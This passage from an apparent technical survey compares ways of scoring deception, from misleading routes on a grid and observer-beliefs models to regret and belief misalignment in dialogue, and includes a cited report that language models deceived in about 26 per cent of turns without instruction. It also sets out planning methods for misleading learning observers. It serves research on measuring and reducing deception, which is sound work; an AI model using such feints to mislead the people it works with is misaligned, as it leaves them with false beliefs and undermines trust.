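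sum of −log ρ = log [P(true role at the start) / P(true role at the end)].

So if the observer updates consistently, the total depends only on the starting and ending beliefs. On the grid, the belief is in the true goal rather than the true role, and it starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.982 on all three routes.

| After step | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.64 | 0 | 2.36 |
| 6 | −0.67 | 0 | 2.36 |
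| 9 | −0.67 | −0.64 | 2.36 |
| 12 | | | 0 |
| On arrival | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The agent on Route C gains 2.36 by walking left, but it has to lose all of this before reaching its goal. Every other route between the same two points has the same total, even with round trips, so a planner maximizing the total would have no reason to prefer one. Chen and colleagues' log-likelihood ratio is the same for all three routes on arrival for a similar reason.

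A hidden role is different because the game may end without revealing it. If the observer's belief in the red soldier's role falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and stays there, the total is 1.39, and no later rise in belief cancels it. The total doesn't show when the observer was wrong, which matters if a decision came halfway through the game. It also leaves out mistaken beliefs the observer already held, which is why the weak signaller in Ward and colleagues' war game would score zero.

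Discounting prevents the cancellation. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the totals become −0.63 for Route A, −0.34 for Route B and 1.08 for Route C. This order is sensible, but it arises only because the agent gains reward early and loses it late. The agent can raise its total by delaying the loss, and making ten round trips beside the decoy increases Route C's total to 1.98. With the factor of 0.99 that Aitchison and colleagues used in training, the totals are −0.67, −0.63 and −0.40, so most of the difference between the routes disappears. Their bonuses don't cancel exactly even without discounting, because the network only estimates the beliefs, and the program clips extreme values and ignores most observers who are out of sight.

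Adding up only the rewards for misleading steps doesn't solve the problem either. Route C would then score 2.36 and the other two routes 0, but an agent could earn 0.62 any number of times by stepping left from the start and back.

For paths, it is better to score the observer's error after each step than the change in that error. Godfrey-Smith suggests −log₂ P(true state) as the distance between what a signal conveys and the truth. For example, an observer who gives the true state a probability of one half is 1 bit away from it. Averaged over the steps of a route, this distance is 0.09 bits for Route A, 0.67 for Route B and 2.65 for Route C. This average ranks the routes in the same order as Dragan and colleagues' integral but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. As with the mean belief, the agent can raise its score by lingering beside the decoy.

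### Behaviour shown and behaviour expected

Other measures compare the agent's behaviour with what the observer expects. McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016) defines deception along these lines. As Fallis and Lewis describe it, a sender deceives if it benefits from using a signal differently from the population as a whole. They reply that a sender can depart from the usual pattern and still inform the receiver. Suppose three states are equally likely, and a signal normally changes their probabilities to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, but one unusual sender never uses it in the third state. When that sender uses it in the first state, the receiver's belief in the truth rises from 1/3 to 2/5, but the definition counts this as misuse.

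The usual way to measure such a departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an agent chooses actions with probabilities P and the observer expects probabilities Q, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = sum over actions a of P(a) × log [P(a) / Q(a)].

It is zero if the two are identical and infinite if the agent does something the observer thought impossible.

This quantity also limits the reward in the hidden-role game. If the red soldier behaves as the observer expects a red soldier to, its average value of log ρ is the divergence between red behaviour and the observer's overall expectation. A divergence can't be negative, so the soldier's average reward can't be positive. With the probabilities in the example, its average reward at the first step is −0.39. To make its true role look less likely on average, an agent must depart from what the observer expects of that role. Against an observer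 who knows its actual strategy, the highest average reward it can get is zero, by acting just like the other roles. This is another reason to doubt that the blue soldiers did worse than guessing, unless their predictions lagged behind red's changing behaviour.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses the divergence to measure how effective a deception is. In its game, a buyer walks to an apple or an orange while a seller watches. The seller infers which fruit the buyer likes and sets prices for a second sale. A naive buyer weighs only the distance and its own taste. A more sophisticated buyer always takes a nearby apple, even if it prefers oranges, so that the seller will charge less for an orange later. If a seller expects such a buyer to take the apple one time in four and the buyer always takes it, the divergence is 2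 bits.

A large divergence means the seller has the wrong model of the buyer, which isn't quite the same as drawing the wrong conclusion. Suppose an agent on a grid has a true goal on the right and a decoy on the left. An observer expects it to move left, up or right with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 if it is heading for the true goal, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 if it is heading for the decoy. The table gives the divergences for agents that always make the same move.

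| Move | From true-goal behaviour | From decoy behaviour | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.30 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Up | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Right | 0.92 | 2.30 | −1.39 |

If we judge actions only by their divergence from true-goal behaviour, moving up is less deceptive than moving right, even though moving right points straight to the true goal. Chen and colleagues measure exaggeration by the difference between the two divergences, which doesn't have this fault. This measure can still fail if the agent does something the observer never expects, such as moving down in this example, because both divergences are infinite. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the probabilities.

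For ambiguity, Chen and colleagues try to minimise the largest divergence. In the example, this is 0.69 for an agent that always moves up, and 0.11 for one that moves up 56 per cent of the time, left 22 per cent and right 22 per cent. But someone watching one agent of the second kind will often see it move left or right, and after either move will give one of the goals a probability of 0.8. The formula therefore measures whether behaviour is ambiguous on average. That suits the teams they study, because an observer who sees many agents at once sees the left and right moves balance out, but it is less suitable for one agent on one path.

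Alon and colleagues also use the divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after the buyer's choice to measure how seriously the seller takes that choice. The divergence measures how far a belief moves but not in which direction. On the grid, the first steps of Route A and Route C both score 0.16 bits, though one informs the observer and the other misleads them.

Their remaining measure is the mutual information between the buyer's preferences and its first choice, which measures how much the choice reveals on average to someone who knows the buyer's strategy. The sophisticated buyer reveals less than the naive one, particularly when one of the fruits is close. Mutual information describes a strategy across all the preferences a buyer might have, so it can't score a single path. It also assumes an observer who is not naive. If the two goals on the grid are equally likely and the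 agent always walks towards the wrong one first, the mutual information between the true goal and the first step is 1 bit, the most possible with two goals, even though that step lowers the naive observer's belief in the true goal to 0.27.

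## Scoring deception by what it costs the observer

A false belief may cost an observer a great deal or nothing at all, depending on what the observer does about it and when. Suppose the observer on the shared grid has one guard and must send it to one of the goals after step 6. On Route A the observer's belief in the true goal is 0.982, so the guard goes to the right place. On Route B the goals are tied and the observer has to guess. On Route C the belief is 0.047, and the guard goes to the decoy. An observer who can wait until step 14 chooses correctly on all three routes, because by then the agent on Route C has turned back and the belief in the true goal has risen to 0.881. (The agent on Route A or B arrives at step 10, so on those routes the late choice helps only if a guard is still useful after the agent arrives.)

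A score based only on the observer's beliefs leaves out the observer's deadline and options. Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) object in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* that maximizing such scores produces "deception for the sake of deception". They want an agent to deceive only when doing so improves its performance, which is close to Skyrms's condition that the sender of a deceptive signal must benefit.

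### A reward that depends on the observer's belief

An early general version of this idea came from control theory. *Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) gives the agent a reward L(s, B, a, t), where s is the agent's state, B the observer's belief, a the action and t the time. The agent maximizes its total reward and can do so partly by changing B. The paper defines deception as any use of knowledge about how the observer's beliefs change, or how those beliefs affect the reward, to choose better actions.

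The definition includes the belief scores as special cases. If the reward at each step is minus the observer's belief in the true goal, maximizing the total is the same as minimizing Dragan and colleagues' sum. L can also describe what the observer does to the agent. In the main example, robbers choose among three banks while the police try to work out which one they want. For each step the robbers spend at their true goal, they gain 10 if the police suspect another bank and lose 10 if the police suspect the right one.

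The police in this example suspect one bank at a time. After each move by the robbers, they keep their suspicion with probability 0.9. Otherwise they pick at random from the banks the robbers just moved closer to. Robbers who go straight to their bank and stay there eventually average −10 per step, because the police find out and never change their minds. The best deceptive policy averages about 3.9. Under it, the robbers stay at their bank until the police suspect it, feint towards another bank until the police believe the feint, and then return. Robbers who know only that the police revise their suspicion with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 can still average about 3.5.

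Applied to the shared grid, this observer gives a surprising result. Suppose the observer is equally likely to suspect either goal at the start.

| Route | Chance that the observer suspects the true goal on arrival | Expected reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | −1.8 |
| B | 0.67 | −3.4 |
| C | 0.73 | −4.5 |

The direct route does best. It ends with six steps that approach both goals, during which the observer gradually forgets what it learned from the first four. Route C ends with seven steps that point only to the true goal. Most belief scores rank the routes in the opposite order, partly because this observer forgets and partly because the reward depends only on what the observer suspects once the agent arrives.

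Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that an observer without memory will fall for the same trick repeatedly. Their framework also allows observers with memory, and beliefs about things other than a goal. In another example, the observer knows the goal but not always where the agent is. The agent can use camouflage that works 90 per cent of the time, which reduces its reward by 5 per move, and it gets no reward while the observer's estimate of its position is within one cell of the truth. The best policy is to approach the goal under camouflage, stay until the observer notices, and then walk away in plain view before sneaking back.

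This generality makes the total reward hard to use as a score for deceptiveness. Doubling every payoff doubles the total, even though the agent moves the same way and the observer believes the same things. The total also includes everything else the agent gains or loses along the way.

### The Eater and the Mover

A score needs a more definite payoff, such as the resources an observer wastes at the wrong goal. *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes a Mover that crosses a grid to collect bananas at one of two goals. After each step, an Eater eats one banana at either goal or half a banana at each. It wants to eat as many as possible at the Mover's true goal but doesn't know which goal that is. The score is the number of bananas eaten at the true goal by the time the Mover arrives, so lower is better for the Mover.

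Each step in the game is either ambiguous, changing the Mover's distance to both goals by the same amount, or explicit, bringing the Mover closer to one goal and further from the other. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that the Mover does best by taking a shortest path with all its ambiguous steps first. After an explicit step, the Eater eats at the goal that the Mover approached. After an ambiguous step, the Eater adds the number of bananas already eaten at each goal to the Mover's remaining distance from that goal. It then eats at the goal with the lower total, or splits its eating equally between the goals if the totals are equal.

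This Eater is cautious and maximizes its worst-case result across the two possible goals. The next table compares it with a naive Eater that eats wherever the shared observer model gives the higher probability and splits the banana if the probabilities tie.

| Route | Steps | Eaten at the true goal by the cautious Eater | Eaten at the true goal by the naive Eater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 |
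| B | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 16 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| C with ten round trips beside the decoy | 36 | 18.5 | 4.5 |

An Eater that knew the true goal would eat 10 bananas there while the Mover took a shortest path. Route B saves 3 of those bananas against either Eater, which is half a banana for each ambiguous step. Rostobaya and colleagues interpret this saving as the value of the information that the Eater lacks.

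Route C is the best of the three against the naive Eater but worse than Route B against the cautious one. The cautious Eater eats three bananas at the decoy while the Mover walks left, and three more there during the first half of the climb. It then splits the next three and eats seven at the true goal on the way back. The proof that exaggeration never helps the Mover counts bananas in the same way. A step towards the decoy saves at most one banana later, but the Mover has to undo it with an explicit step that loses one. In the paper's example, a path that takes its ambiguous steps first loses 4 bananas, one that takes its explicit steps first loses 5, and one that feints towards the decoy loses 6.

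The last row of the table shows an advantage of this score over the mean belief. Each round trip beside the decoy lowers the mean belief, but pacing saves no bananas against either Eater and loses ten more against the cautious one.

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, replace the worst case with an average weighted by each goal's initial probability. They also allow any road network instead of an open grid. They criticize earlier planners for defining success by the observer's beliefs without accounting for how those beliefs affect the observer's actions, which leaves it unclear how much deception a mission needs.

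Their defender watches for progress towards the goal that was more probable at the start. At each step, it sends resources to that goal with a probability equal to the share of the step that brought the agent closer to it than ever before. Otherwise, it sends them to the other goal. Every route that reaches the more probable goal without visiting the other draws the same expected amount of resources, equal to the goal's distance from the start. If that is the agent's true goal, Route A, Route B, Route C and the 36-step version of Route C all score 10, so the score can't rank them, although they look very different to a naive observer. The agent still has to vary its route, because the defender could exploit a fixed habit.

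When the goals start out equally probable, the defender can watch either one. If it chooses by coin toss, the expected totals for Routes A, B and C are 9, 7 and 8.5, the same as for the cautious Eater.

Pan and colleagues reverse the roles. A defender who knows which of several assets is real divides resources among all of them, while an attacker watches and tries to work out where to go. Every resource unit the defender places at a decoy is unavailable to the real asset, so the loss and benefit from deception are measured in the same units. The planner can then decide how much deception is worthwhile without choosing a weight for it.

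### The value of a belief

An observer may also have a single chance to interfere. Suttle and colleagues consider one who can place an obstacle at one of several points and wants to lengthen the agent's journey as much as possible. Let J(i, G) be the agent's lowest cost of reaching goal G if the observer makes intervention i, and b(G) the observer's belief in G. The observer picks the intervention i* that has the highest average cost under b. They define two values for this belief:

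observer value = maximum over i of the sum over goals G of b(G) × J(i, G)

agent value = J(i*, true goal).

The observer value is the cost the observer expects to impose, and the agent value is the cost the agent will actually incur. The agent plans a path through positions where one of these values is low.

Suppose an obstacle in front of either goal on the grid raises the cost of reaching that goal from 10 to 18. After six steps, the values are as follows.

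| Route | Belief in the true goal | Observer value | Agent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.982 | 17.9 | 18 |
| B | 0.500 | 14 | 14 on average |
| C | 0.047 | 17.6 | 10 |

Minimizing the observer value favours Route B and minimizing the agent value favours Route C, which is why Suttle and colleagues associate the first with ambiguity and the second with exaggeration. The observer value is almost as high on Route C as on Route A, because an observer who is confidently wrong expects the obstacle to work.

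The link with ambiguity depends on the obstacles being about equally effective. If the observer can obstruct only the decoy, the observer value on the grid is lowest when the observer is certain of the true goal. Route A would then score as the most deceptive because it reveals the goal at once. The agent value would be 10 on every route, which is correct because this observer's beliefs don't matter to the agent.

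Suttle and colleagues tested both values on two maps, using Savas and colleagues' maximum-entropy observer. In each run the agent followed its plan until the observer placed an obstacle, then took the shortest remaining path. They compared the total distance with the results for planners using Savas and colleagues' two costs and for a conservative planner that prepares for the worst possible intervention.

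The results depended on when the observer acted. On each map, the observer's belief and the agent's total cost were both especially sensitive to the agent's position during a certain period. On the first map, this period was steps 1 to 5, when the new methods beat the older costs and did at least as well as the conservative planner. On the second map, it was steps 19 to 30, when the new methods beat the older exaggeration cost throughout, but the older ambiguity cost overtook them after step 26. Outside these periods, the older costs did better on the first map, and results on the second were mixed.

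This pattern probably arises because the planner's objective adds up the value of the observer's belief over all the positions the agent visits, although the observer acts only once. If the observer were known to act after step 6, only the belief at step 6 would matter. Suttle and colleagues give no formula for finding the sensitive period in advance, so the planner can't yet put more weight on it. The new methods do have a practical advantage, because their computing time grows only in proportion to the number of places for an obstacle, whereas the conservative planner's doubles with each additional place.

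### Regret

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) scores deception by the loss to the person deceived. In its example, a seller, Sam, tells a buyer, Luca, about some features of a house, and Luca then decides whether to go to a showing. Sam can't mention everything, so some omissions are innocent. A true statement can also mislead Luca, and a false one can correct a mistaken belief Luca already had. The score therefore depends on how well Luca does after the conversation, not on whether each statement was true.

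They compare this with how well Luca would have done without the conversation:

regret = (listener's reward from acting on prior beliefs) − (listener's reward after the speaker's messages).

Both rewards are expected totals in the true state of the world. Positive regret means the speaker deceived the listener, who would have been better off not listening. Negative regret means the speaker was altruistic, and zero means the speaker was neutral. These signs follow the paper's description in words. The printed formula subtracts the terms in the opposite order, so using it as written would label helpful speakers deceptive.

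In the grid example, the guard gets a reward of 1 for choosing the right goal and 0 for choosing the wrong one. Under the guard's prior beliefs, the expected reward is 0.5. If the guard has to leave after step 6, regret is −0.5 for Route A, 0 for Route B and 0.5 for Route C. If the guard can leave after step 14, regret is −0.5 for all three.

Regret can reflect belief as well as action, because the analyst chooses what counts as a reward. *Task regret* uses the listener's practical outcome, such as finding a suitable house. *Belief regret* uses the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. If the reward at each step on the grid is the belief in the true goal, belief regret is 0.5 minus that belief, summed over all steps. This gives −4.4 for Route A, −1.5 for Route B and 2.8 for Route C. Ten round trips at the start of Route A leave its score unchanged, because the observer's belief stays at its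 prior value of 0.5. The same trips did change the mean belief. Ten round trips beside the decoy still raise Route C's score, to 11.9, because the observer is wrong for longer.

Regret also captures the deception in the firefly mimic's flash, which Skyrms's measure counted as informative. If the male would otherwise have flown on, his regret is positive because the flash leads him to his death.

### Comparison with people's judgments

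Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated ten interactions in each of three scenarios, for 1,500 ratings in total. The scenarios were a buyer and a seller bargaining over a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, and two colleagues making small talk. A language model turned the speaker's abstract actions into ordinary sentences. The table gives the correlation of each score with the ratings.

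| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined regret | Best language-model rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The combined score has some advantage over its parts because a regression learned its weights. But with 500 ratings per scenario, an irrelevant part would add very little, so people probably do consider both beliefs and outcomes. More importantly for measures of the listener's loss, task regret predicted the ratings less well than belief regret in every scenario. In the house scenario, task regret accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and belief regret for about 45 per cent. These people judged deception more by what the listener ended up believing than by what the listener lost.

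The same researchers moved further towards belief in their next study. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, use the name "deceptive regret" for a different quantity, the average size of the change in the listener's beliefs after each of the speaker's statements. They point out that this can't tell a correction from a deception. Their replacement is *belief misalignment*:

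belief misalignment = (error of the listener's final beliefs − error of the initial beliefs) / (number of statements by the speaker).

The error is the total distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth across a list of facts, such as whether the house has a garage. A language model estimates those beliefs from the conversation.

Twenty people rated 60 dialogues between language models for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.738 for the size of the belief change. Three scores based on a language model's judgement of each statement had correlations between 0.584 and 0.672. The gap between the top two correlations is small for so few dialogues. If each dialogue is treated as one observation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the highest correlation is about 0.67 to 0.87.

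Belief misalignment suits conversations, which can end with the listener still mistaken. It fails on the grid, where every route ends with the observer's belief in the true goal at 0.982. Routes A and B both score −0.048, and Route C scores −0.030 only because the formula divides the same improvement by 16 steps instead of 10.

Abdulhai and colleagues also report that language models deceived in about 26 per cent of their turns without being told to. This figure matches the average of a language model's yes-or-no verdicts on single statements, so it doesn't depend on the new score. The models, among them GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, are now several generations old. One of the Llama models, trained by trial and error to keep belief misalignment low, had a misalignment score of 0.11 in the house task, 77.6 per cent below the standard version's 0.49. The paper calls the loss in performance insignificant,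 but the task score was 0.40 instead of 0.53.

### Where cost and deception come apart

A deception that changes no decision has a task regret of zero. If the observer on the grid has no guard to send, Route C scores the same as Route A, even though the observer believes something false for eleven steps. This scoring is reasonable for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing deception, but less useful for finding out whether an agent tends to mislead people, because the next observer may have a guard.

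Helpful lies score even better when deception is measured by regret. A commenter on the forum post *Formalizing Deception* imagines a woman who believes that an invisible dragon lives in her garage. A friend tells her, falsely, that dragons can't stand the smell of motor oil. She notices a puddle of oil on the garage floor and concludes that there is no dragon. The lie leaves her better informed, so the friend counts as altruistic under this measure, but she might still reasonably object to the lie.

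Abdulhai and colleagues argue that regret can capture white lies if the analyst chooses the listener's reward carefully. Rewarding the listener for accurate beliefs would make many harmless lies count as deceptive. It wouldn't capture the dragon example, where the belief became more accurate, unless the reward also penalized hearing lies. The analyst would then need another way to identify a lie before calculating regret. Abdulhai and colleagues leave open a related case, in which a listener's beliefs become slightly less accurate overall but more accurate on the points that affect the outcome.

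Honest bad news causes the opposite error. Suppose Luca thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the house is suitable, and going to the showing is worth 1 if it is and −1 if it isn't. The house is in fact suitable. Sam truthfully mentions that the roof leaked last year. Luca's estimate drops to 40 per cent, so Luca stays at home and loses the 1 that the showing would have been worth. Sam's honest statement has a regret of 1, the same as a lie with the same effect.

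Averaging over many houses would mostly remove this error. If Luca gives honest warnings their proper weight, they help Luca avoid more than one unsuitable house for each suitable one missed. A listener who updates correctly can't lose on average by learning something true. Positive regret over a long series is therefore better evidence of deception than positive regret on one occasion, but a score for a single path covers only one occasion.

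The observer's loss can also jump when its beliefs change gradually. If the guard must go to the more probable goal, lowering its belief in the true goal from 0.51 to 0.49 sends it to the wrong goal and causes the full loss, while lowering that belief from 0.95 to 0.55 causes no loss. Task regret therefore misses the larger change, even if one more step of the same kind would have changed the guard's decision.

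### The choice of baseline

The observer's cost is always a difference from some baseline outcome, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a route counts as deceptive. The next table shows the cost under different baselines for the observer who sends the guard after step 6.

| Baseline | Observer's reward under the baseline | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on prior beliefs | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
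| Watching a shortest path chosen at random | 0.998 | −0.002 | 0.498 | 0.998 |
| Knowing the true goal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Route B is neutral by the first baseline, as Price and colleagues would expect of an ambiguous path. By the other baselines, the observer loses half as much from Route B as from Route C. The middle row gives one possible standard for how much an ordinary path should reveal. Of the 210 shortest paths to the true goal, Route B is the only one that leaves the observer undecided after six steps. An observer used to agents that choose among these paths at random would lose almost half a unit when an agent takes Route B. But Route B is the ordinary path for an agent that always goes straight up first.

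The row for prior beliefs uses silence as the alternative to communication. That makes sense for Sam, who could have said nothing, but an agent that has to reach its goal can't avoid moving. Assuming the observer knows the true goal sets a demanding baseline, because everything the observer failed to learn then counts against the agent, including what no path could have revealed by step 6.

*Formalizing Deception* proposes a baseline that removes only part of the evidence. In its example, a police officer, Alice, questions a suspect, Bob, and either convicts him or lets him go. She gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. An imaginary third person, Judy, wants what Alice wants but also knows whether Bob is guilty and how each observation affects Alice. A set of observations is deceptive if Judy would prefer Alice to decide without it. Regret compares the whole conversation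 with none of it, whereas Judy can identify the parts that made Alice's decision worse.

The post accepts that Judy will sometimes remove the truth. If Bob is innocent but was the last person to see the victim alive, that fact makes a wrongful conviction more likely, so it counts as deceptive even if Bob reports it honestly. A successful lie by an innocent Bob doesn't count, because it helps Alice reach the right decision. The definition ignores Bob's motives, and the post suggests that no single definition may capture both his honesty and his effect on Alice.

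Judy can also find two observations deceptive individually but not as a pair. Suppose Alice is inclined to convict Bob, who is innocent. Either of two alibis alone would change her mind, but they contradict each other, so she convicts him after hearing both. Judy would like to remove either alibi, so each is deceptive by this definition. The pair isn't deceptive, because Alice would still convict Bob if Judy removed both.

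The reverse happens on the grid. After six steps of Route C, the observer sends the guard to the decoy. The observer model uses only the agent's last known position, and every position so far favours the decoy. If Judy removes any five of the six observations, the guard still goes to the wrong place. The decision improves only if she removes all six, which leaves the observer guessing, so the six observations are deceptive as a set but no smaller group of them is. An observer that remembered the whole route might give Judy a more detailed answer, but she would have to decide what it should assume about a missing step, since an agent that reappears three columns to the left must have walked there.

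## Observers who learn or expect to be deceived

Most of the scores so far assume an observer who meets the agent once and takes its movements at face value. Liu and colleagues planned routes to mislead such an observer, then tested them on people they had warned about deception. The same routes received noticeably different scores from the two kinds of observer.

### Ambiguity between reward functions

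Liu and colleagues treat each possible goal as a reward function, a rule that sets how much reward every action earns. For each reward function r, the agent knows an action value Q_r(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible under r. The model observer compares every observed action with the best one available and adds up the differences:

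Δ_r = sum over observed steps of [Q_r(s, a) − max over a′ of Q_r(s, a′)]

P(r | observed steps) is proportional to P(r) × exp(Δ_r).

The sum is zero if every action was optimal for r and negative otherwise. On the shared grid, without discounting, a first step to the right is optimal for the true goal. For the decoy, it is 2 units worse than the best action, because it takes the agent one step further away instead of one step nearer. The scores are 1 and exp(−2), so the belief in the true goal is 0.88, the same as for the shared observer with b = 1.

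The agent then takes the action that leaves these beliefs with the most entropy. (The printed rule takes the minimum, but the text makes clear that the maximum is intended.) When Liu and colleagues stopped the agent from discarding decoys along the way, it zigzagged, trying to keep every goal equally likely. On the shared grid, the agent takes Route B. Going up keeps the entropy at 1 bit for six steps, and then the rule against moving away from its true goal leaves only a step to the right.

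Liu and colleagues compared this ambiguous agent with an honest one and two "irrational" ones, which mix progress towards the goal with actions that are poor for every goal. They averaged Masters and Sardina's simulation over each path on 40 path-planning layouts and 10 Pacman maps. The honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguous one −0.16, and the irrational ones −0.13 and −0.009. All four averages are negative, so the recognition program still tended to favour the true goal, and ambiguity reduced that goal's lead by only a third. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). The test treated the agents' results as independent even though they came from the same maps, so a map-by-map comparison would probably have given a clearer result. The more irrational agent almost eliminated the lead, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the shortest one.

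In the human study, 69 people saw 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a path and estimated how likely each destination was. After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. Early on, they gave even the honest agent a positive simulation score, meaning that on average they thought some decoy more likely than the true goal. The recognition program never did this. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected a trick and discounted the obvious destination. They also note that people judge distances less accurately than a program does, which could make any agent look more deceptive. Including a group that was not warned about deception would have helped to separate these explanations. Chen and colleagues did vary the warning in their study of teams, and found that it had no consistent effect.

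### An observer who learns from every journey

An observer can be warned that an agent may deceive, and can also learn from experience how it does so. Cao and colleagues use an observer that learns this way. It is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it. They first trained it on shortest paths, so it began with no experience of deception. In each episode, it reads the agent's coordinates for the first 40 to 60 per cent of a journey and assigns a probability to each of five goals. It then receives the complete path and the true goal, and adjusts its parameters once before the next episode.

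Deceptiveness here is the probability that the network assigns to the true goal after seeing the partial path, so lower scores mean more deception. Under the same rule, with the shared grid and observer, Route A scores 0.98, Route B 0.5 and Route C 0.05. Adding ten round trips beside the decoy doesn't change Route C's score. But adding ten at the start of Route A lowers its score from 0.98 to 0.5, because the part of the path that the observer sees then ends before the agent has set off for the goal. Cao and colleagues limit this kind of delay by penalizing the agent for every step and ending each episode after 150 steps.

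Their tests ran for 400 episodes on maps of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells, with 100 repetitions. Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model did fairly well at first, since the observer had seen only shortest paths. Its performance then declined steadily because it kept to much the same route, and the network learned which goal that route led to. A later version of the model, from Lewis and Miller's *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023), declined too. Lewis and Miller found that the original fails when an agent has to learn its action values by trial and error, because the agent explores the wrong parts of the map. Their agent follows its deceptive policy during training, which solves this problem but doesn't help against an observer that is also learning.

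An agent can respond by adjusting its policy after each episode to lower the observer's probability for the true goal. Cao and colleagues tested an agent that does this and found that it also became less deceptive over time. They attribute this to the observer having changed by the next episode, so that the agent's adjustments are always out of date. Their own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, makes the same adjustments, but after every two episodes it also updates the policy from which the agent starts the next two. It changes this starting policy in the direction that would have made the agent's policy at the end of the last two episodes more deceptive.

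With this method, the observer gave the true goal a lower probability than with any other method throughout the 400 episodes, on both sizes of map, though the paths were slightly longer. Cao and colleagues present these results as curves and don't state the size of the gain. They also tested the agents against "pirates" that chase the agent towards whichever goal the observer thinks most likely. They ran 100 trials for each observer experience level, which was 50, 200 or 400 episodes. The pirates caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slowest for the new method.

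The evidence for the gain is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Cao and colleagues prove that the additional step contains a term that anticipates how the observer will learn, but for simplicity their proof covers a version that takes this step after every episode. In their experiments, that version performed about as well as the agent without the step. Calculating the term would also require the observer's parameters, and the agent receives only the observer's predictions. The new agent's paths became much more varied than the simpler learner's, and this variety alone may explain much of its success. The comparison didn't include an agent that picked at random among several deceptive routes, which would have tested this.

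It is also unclear whether the goal changed during a run. The paper's appendix describes choosing the true goal at random at the start of each episode, but also choosing one combination of start and goal at the beginning of an experiment. If the goal stayed the same for 400 episodes, the observer could learn to name it without watching the path, and falling scores would partly reflect this knowledge rather than skill at reading the agent's movements.

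### Beliefs that persist and confidence that falls

An observer's history also matters within a single journey. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, try to predict which goal a fallible person will believe in, whether or not it is the right one. Their observer carries its beliefs forward from each step to the next:

new belief in g is proportional to (old belief in g) × exp(−β × cost difference of g).

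Here β measures the observer's confidence. It is 1 if the latest move was on a least-cost path to the goal the observer already favoured, and it shrinks exponentially with any extra cost the move added. On the grid, a step away from the favoured goal adds 2 units of cost, which gives a β of 0.14. Moves the observer expected therefore count for more than surprising ones.

In one of their examples, an agent zigzags between two decoys and then goes to the true goal. When it arrives, the ordinary formula gives the true goal a probability of 0.49 and the first decoy 0.29. The extended model gives them 0.04 and 0.96. Carrying beliefs forward is enough to produce a similar effect on Route C, even if β stays at 0.5. The average belief in the true goal drops from 0.32 to 0.02, and when the agent reaches the true goal, the observer is still almost certain that it is heading for the decoy. Masters and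 Sardina's radius, within which no position can deceive, doesn't apply to this observer, because the limit depends on how the observer reasons as well as on the map.

This use of Bayes' rule is no more correct, because the cost difference already covers the whole journey from the start, so multiplying by it at every step counts the early moves repeatedly. Masters, Kirley and Smith accept that such reasoning may be wrong but consider it predictable. They cite an experiment by Mor Vered, Gal Kaminka and Sivan Biham in which people ruled out goals too quickly and kept believing in a goal after they should have judged it unlikely. The experiment supports the general idea, but Masters, Kirley and Smith illustrate their own formula only with worked examples. The formula probably overstates how long beliefs last in some cases, since most people who saw an agent stop at a goal would change their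 minds.

The model also includes attention and memory. If several things happen at once, the observer remembers only one, chosen by how noticeable it is and how well it fits a sensible plan for some goal. The observer also forgets older observations over time and treats the earliest one it still remembers as the starting point. On Route C, an observer who has forgotten the three steps to the left remembers only the agent's climb, which brought it closer to both goals by the same amount. If that observer also keeps no earlier beliefs, it considers the goals equally likely at step 9, so the feint has stopped working before the agent turns back.

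An observer may become less certain, rather than more, when an agent's behaviour stops making sense. In 2019, Masters and Sardina proposed a version of their observer that does this by adjusting b. For each goal, it divides the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the start by the lowest cost of doing so via everything observed so far. It then takes the highest of these ratios and raises it to a chosen power to get b. The highest ratio is 1 if the agent's behaviour is still efficient for at least one goal.

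The ratio stays at 1 for the first nine steps of Route C, because the agent is on a shortest path to the decoy. After ten round trips at the start of Route A, the ratio is 1/3. If the power is 2, b falls to 1/9, and the belief in the true goal on arrival is 0.71, compared with 0.9997 without the round trips. A score based on belief would count this as a gain for the agent. But Masters and Sardina also suggest treating low confidence as a warning of possible deception and a reason to watch the same agent more closely next time, so the round trips would also make the agent's behaviour more conspicuous.

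### Suspicious plans

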